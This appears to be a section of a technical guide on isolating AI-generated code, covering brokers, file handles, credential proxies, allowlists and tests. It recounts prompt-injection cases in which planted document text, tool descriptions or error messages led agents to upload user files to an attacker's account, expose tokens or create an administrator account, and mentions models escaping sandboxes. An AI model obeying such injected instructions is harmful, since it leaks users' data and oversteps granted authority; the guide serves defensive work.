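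The boundary must be in place before the runtime processes any untrusted input. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Those settings could start commands, so a sandbox that started later would not have contained them. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's decision before reading the settings.

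Sandboxed code can affect the system outside the sandbox later through the files it changes. If generated code can modify a build script, its changes will run with a developer's permissions when the developer runs that script outside the sandbox. Claude Code blocks writes to some such files, including shell start-up files and Git hooks, but no list can cover every script that somebody may run. The report reader avoids this problem because its code has read-only access to the reports.

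Some ordinary settings remove most of a sandbox's protection. For example, giving a sandbox the socket that controls Docker effectively gives it access to the host. Mature components can be safer than new ones. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp were dependable across its products, and that the failures were in parts it had built itself. This is one company's experience, but a good reason for a small team to configure an existing sandbox instead of writing one.

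Even so, a sandbox lowers the risk without removing it, as the escapes by its own models that Anthropic reported in May 2026 show.

The developers of the report reader can catch many configuration mistakes by testing the sandbox before the runtime accepts tasks. The runtime could run a short program inside the sandbox that tries to open the key file, read the password and connect to an outside server. If any attempt succeeds, the runtime should stop. This test would reveal a forgotten `--unshare-net` before generated code could use the network, but passing it would not prove that the sandbox has no flaws.

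## How does isolated code get the access it needs?

A program in a sealed sandbox can't harm anything outside it, but it also can't read a report, query a database or install a package. Developers have to grant it some access, and doing so carelessly can undo most of the isolation.

For files, a shared directory is often enough. Anthropic's Cowork can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. An overlay filesystem puts the code's changes in a separate layer that somebody can inspect, apply or discard. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment warns that even a read-only code directory may contain credentials. To use a database or a web service, the code usually needs a broker, a process outside the sandbox that performs a fixed set of operations for it.

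### Brokers and handles

The runtime opens a message channel, such as a pair of connected sockets, before it starts the sandbox. Generated code sends a request over the channel. The broker checks the request, carries it out with its own rights, and returns only the result. The RLM library's Modal environment handles model queries this way.

The messages should be plain data, such as JSON. Loading data in Python's `pickle` format can run code, and connections in the `multiprocessing` module use that format. A broker that accepted pickled messages would let the sandboxed program run code outside the sandbox.

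The operations also have to be narrow. This broker would be a serious mistake:

```python
def answer(request):
    if request["op"] == "read":
        return open(request["path"]).read()
```

The broker runs with the runtime's rights, so when isolated code asks it for `/srv/secrets/api.key`, the request succeeds. The sandbox still works as configured, but the broker has become a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, because it uses its own rights on behalf of a caller that lacks them.

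Developers can check each path before opening it, but such checks are easy to get wrong. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* describes a flaw in a file server that Anthropic published for the Model Context Protocol. The server checked only whether a path began with the path of a permitted directory, so permission for `/mnt/finance/data` also covered `/mnt/finance/data-archived`. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) records a related flaw, in which symbolic links inside a permitted directory could lead to files outside it. Later versions fixed both flaws.

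A broker can resolve all links before it checks the path, but The Go Blog points out that this leaves a race condition. Another program may replace a file with a link after the check and before the broker opens the file.

A handle to one directory avoids the race. The broker opens the directory once, then opens every file relative to that handle. It checks each name while opening the file and refuses any that lead outside the directory. Go has offered this as `os.Root` since version 1.24. According to Go's source comments, the handle keeps referring to the same directory even if somebody moves it, though a few operations, such as changing a file's permissions, still have a race on Unix. Developers who call the operating system directly need more care because, according to Go's design proposal, the usual Unix call, `openat`, accepts absolute paths and follows links out of the directory. Linux's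 newer `openat2` can refuse both.

The report reader's broker can avoid accepting names altogether:

```python
import os

folder = os.open("/srv/reports", os.O_RDONLY)
names = sorted(os.listdir(folder))
files = [os.open(name, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_NOFOLLOW, dir_fd=folder)
         for name in names]

def answer(request):
    if request["op"] == "list":
        return names
    if request["op"] == "read":
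        data = os.pread(files[request["report"]], 1_000_000, 0)
        return data.decode(errors="replace")
    raise PermissionError("no such operation")
```

The broker opens the reports without following links, and the program requests them by number, such as 0 or 3. These numbers are opaque handles that mean nothing outside the broker's table. The program can guess any number, but the table contains only the reports for this task, so the handles do not need to be secret. If users have access to different reports, each user needs a separate table.

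### Keeping credentials outside

Generated code may have to call a service that requires a key. A credential proxy lets it do so without holding the key. The code sends its request to the proxy, which checks the destination, adds the key and forwards the request.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement for agents in healthcare. An audit had found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that every account could read, and in project folders. The new design puts all keys in a small container beside each agent. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the proxy, within its limits on rate, size and destination, but cannot take the keys and use them elsewhere.

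Encryption makes this harder. If the program encrypts its request for the final server, a proxy in between can't read it or add a key. Anthropic gives two solutions:

- A custom tool asks a service outside the sandbox to make the whole request. Nothing has to intercept encrypted traffic, but developers have to write a tool for each service.
- A proxy decrypts each request and encrypts it again before forwarding it. This works with existing programs, but the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs also ignore proxy settings, including Node.js's `fetch()` by default.

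Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company moved credentials out of reach in its hosted agent service. The agent loop, the generated code and the access tokens originally shared one container, so an attacker only had to inject an instruction that got the model to read its own environment. With the tokens, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered issuing weaker tokens, but that would have relied on an assumption about what a model can't do with them, and models keep improving.

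In the new design, a vault outside the sandbox holds the credentials for external tools. A proxy accepts a token tied to the session, fetches the matching credential and makes the call. Anthropic also moved the agent loop out of the container, which cut the median wait for the model's first output by roughly 60% because a session no longer waits for a container it may never use.

For Git, the service connects each repository's token to the local copy during setup. Git normally stores a remote server's address in a file inside the repository, so a team that copies this design should make sure the token isn't in that file. The web version of Claude Code is stricter. Anthropic says the Git program in the sandbox has a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy attaches the real token only after checks, such as whether a push goes to the configured branch.

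In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a credential proxy that their company sells. Code in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, but the researchers could not find the key in the code's environment, in the files they checked or in the request as the code saw it. Three outside servers that repeat back whatever they receive did not get the key either. All 16 probes gave the expected result, which is encouraging, but the test was small and run by the vendor.

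In the same study, Kenney and colleagues point out that an agent using a proxy can still write if the key allows writing. On their 25-point risk scale, they lowered the score for code finding a credential from 20 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many rights only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements, not measurements, but the difference makes sense. Developers still have to request a key with fewer rights or make the proxy refuse some operations.

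### Anthropic's approved-domain failure

Many sandboxes restrict the network with an allowlist of domains. A flaw in two of Anthropic's products showed that such a list can allow much broader access than it appears to.

In 2025, Anthropic let the code sandbox of its chat service make network requests. The default setting, "Package managers only", also allowed requests to `api.anthropic.com`, Anthropic's own API. The API's file upload function stores files in the account whose key comes with the request. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed that this key did not have to be the user's. An attacker could put instructions and their own key in a document, and if the model followed them, the user's data would go to the attacker's account.

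The researcher reported this on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, and five days later said it should not have. The researcher had suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Cowork, which launched in January 2026, had the same weakness. Two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated it with a folder of confidential property files and a document that contained hidden instructions. The agent uploaded a loan estimate to another account without asking for approval. The test used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but a similar attack worked on the stronger Opus 4.5. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the earlier report but had not fixed the problem.

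The virtual machine contained the code, the network filter correctly recognised an approved domain, and the API accepted a valid key, so no component had malfunctioned. Anthropic could not remove the domain from the approved list, because Cowork cannot work without the API.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the API. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from other addresses. The servers could not have done this check, because requests from Cowork look the same as those from any other client. But the proxy runs in the same virtual machine as the generated code, so a program that gained full control of the machine might be able to bypass it.

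Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and now prefers to call it a "capability grant". In Miller's terms, permission to connect to a server brings authority to do everything the server allows anyone who connects to do, including people with other accounts. A site that hosts code also accepts uploads, and even a download request can carry data in its address. The researcher behind the first report thought that other domains on the list probably allowed similar attacks.

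The filter also enforces its list of domains imprecisely. By default, it relies on the host name that the program supplies, so code may sometimes reach a different site on the same hosting network. According to Anthropic's documentation, the filter does not otherwise inspect the traffic it passes.

Listing allowed operations is therefore safer than listing allowed domains. For each service, the developers can specify which requests the proxy accepts and which account those requests must use. If the code only needs packages, the company can run an internal server that offers approved packages and forwards no other requests. Somebody then has to maintain that server and add packages when users need them.

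### Attacks that use only permitted operations

Felendler and colleagues tested four attacks on agents that call tools from generated code. Their test system had a database of users and the doors each user could open. The attacks worked with both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and none required escaping the sandbox. The last column of the table lists what could limit each attack.

| What the attacker controlled | What happened | What could limit it |
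|---|---|---|
| The description of a file that the agent read while looking for tools | The program reversed the user's condition and searched for people without access to door C | A check of the answer against the question |
| A tool description that required a harmful step | The program kept failing, and the agent kept rewriting it | A limit on attempts |
| The result of a lookup tool | The program returned another person's doors | A more reliable source for the lookup |
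| An error message | The new program created an administrator account with access to every door | A broker with no operation for creating accounts |

The administrator account is the most serious result and the easiest to prevent. The user's question required only reading, but the program could also call functions that created users and opened doors. If a broker had offered the program only the query needed for the task, the same error message would have had little effect. Felendler and colleagues' claim that this attack is specific to code execution seems doubtful, because an agent that makes ordinary tool calls also reads error messages and could follow instructions in them.

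Narrow operations do little against a reversed condition or a false lookup, because the program can reach a wrong answer using only the operations it is allowed. Felendler and colleagues propose using a second model to examine tool descriptions before the code is written, and results and error messages before the agent reads them. Combined with checks on the code and a sandbox, this blocked all four attacks in every trial. They did not test the combination against attackers who knew about the defences, and a second model is still soft enforcement.

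Logs may not reveal such an attack. Anthropic notes that when planted text leads an agent to send data out, the logs show only a successful, authorised call.

### Converting the report reader

The developers of the report reader can replace its two written rules with enforcement in six steps.

**1. List what the process can do.** They compare the process authority of the runtime with what generated code needs:

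| The process can | Generated code needs it | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| read the reports | yes | offer through a broker |
| read the key file and other private files | no | leave out of the sandbox |
| read the database password | no | remove |
| open network connections | no | close the network |
| query the model provider | no, only the runtime does | keep the key outside |
| use processor time and memory | yes | set limits |

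This step needs no new software, but any access missing from the list may remain open after the conversion.

**2. Run the code in a process with an empty environment.** The runtime starts a new Python interpreter for each program and passes `env={}`, so the process never has the database password. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* begins in a similar way, with a wrapper that removes variables whose names look like credentials. An empty environment is stricter because it doesn't depend on recognising the names. Each program has to wait for an interpreter to start and loses access to saved variables and `read_report`, but it can still open the key file.

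**3. Apply a sandbox.** The bubblewrap command from the previous section works here with the line that shares `/srv/reports` removed. The runtime should start bubblewrap itself with the empty environment. The developers have to install any packages the programs need where programs in the sandbox can read them, and set time and memory limits separately. The code is now contained, but it can't read the reports.

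**4. Replace `read_report` with a broker call.** The runtime adds a short function to the start of each generated program:

```python
def read_report(number):
    channel.write(json.dumps({"op": "read", "report": number}) + "\n")
    channel.flush()
    return json.loads(channel.readline())
```

`channel` is the socket that the runtime opened before it started the sandbox. A similar function lists the reports, so the model's programs hardly change. The broker should run as a separate process under an account that can read only the reports. If it ran inside the runtime, a flaw in how it handles messages could expose everything else the runtime holds.

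The developers now have to maintain a small protocol, and they must write and review a new operation whenever users need something else. For four text files that every user may read, a read-only directory takes less work and is about as safe. The broker becomes worthwhile when different users are allowed to see different reports or when the answers come from a database.

**5. The developers remove secrets from the runtime.** If the runtime doesn't use the database, they delete the database password from its configuration. If users need figures from the database, the broker can run one fixed query through a read-only account. The developers move the model provider's key to a credential proxy, ideally with a spending limit.

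The developers should also replace both secrets, because generated code has had access to them and could have printed them into a conversation that the provider or a log still stores. This step adds another service, and the report reader stops working whenever that service fails.

**6. Test every prohibition.** The developers can turn the start-up check from the previous section into a full test, with a short program that breaks each rule:

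```python
probes = {
    "other files": "open('/srv/secrets/api.key').read()",
    "password":    "import os; os.environ['DB_PASSWORD']",
    "network":     "import socket; socket.create_connection(('10.0.0.5', 80), 3)",
}

for rule, code in probes.items():
    assert succeeds(old_run, code), "broken probe: " + rule
    assert not succeeds(new_run, code), "not enforced: " + rule

assert succeeds(new_run, "read_report(0)")
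```

`succeeds` runs a program and returns whether it finished without an error. `old_run` is the original version with `exec()`, and `new_run` uses the sandbox. The tests run on a separate machine with a dummy key, a dummy password and a small server at the given address.

Each probe has to work in the old version, because otherwise its failure in the sandbox would prove nothing. If the test server were off, for example, the network probe would fail everywhere and the sandbox would appear to block it. The last line checks that legitimate access still works. Without such a check, a sandbox with no network at all would pass, which is why Kenney and colleagues paired their probes.

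The tests need a machine and some upkeep, but they also help with documentation. When a developer adds a prohibition, they can add a probe for it. If nobody can write a probe for a rule, the rule probably belongs in the prompt.

### Code that has to run in a live process

Some generated code can't move to a sandbox because it needs objects that exist only in a running program. *Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes an example, the debugger in an agent runtime. When a Python program catches an unexpected error, the debugger sends a description to an agent, which can inspect the program while it is still running.

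Five of the agent's six tools for this return information, such as the variables saved at the time of the error or what each thread is doing. The sixth, `debugger_eval`, evaluates a model-written expression inside the live process, where it can call functions and change data with the program's full authority. The tool is on by default, and Zhang and Jiang describe it as "not a sandbox".

Under the debugger's prompt, the agent should recommend database changes instead of making them, and reproduce errors without writing real data or contacting outside services. Zhang and Jiang acknowledge that nothing enforces these instructions. The service checks who may connect but has no approval step for individual tools. If a customer's input caused an error in a program that handles payments, a model with access to the live process could read that customer's text.

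An operator can turn the tool off by setting `DEBUGGER_EVAL=0`. Zhang and Jiang have proposed an experiment to measure how much this would reduce the quality of the diagnosis, but they have not run it. The remaining tools still show up to 200 characters of each variable, which is enough to expose many keys.

The agent needs the live process only for inspection. The debugger cannot load a corrected function into the running program or retry the failed call, so the agent's repair changes only source files. The agent can therefore write and test the repair in a sandbox, using a disposable copy of the code and invented data. Zhang and Jiang warn that a temporary directory alone enforces nothing, and that running tests with production credentials gives the agent more authority. The copy should have its own test credentials and a closed network. Some errors will not appear in the sandbox, especially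 those that depend on timing or the state of an outside service.

The operator can also run a second instance of the program without production credentials, send it recorded or artificial requests, and turn on `debugger_eval` only there. If the tool has to stay on in production, the operator can only reduce what the live process can do. The process could use a database account with access to only a few tables, and a separate service could hold the payment keys and accept only specific requests. An operating-system sandbox around the whole program would limit which files and connections it can use. The process must still keep the rights it needs for its normal work, and any expression the model writes can use all of them.
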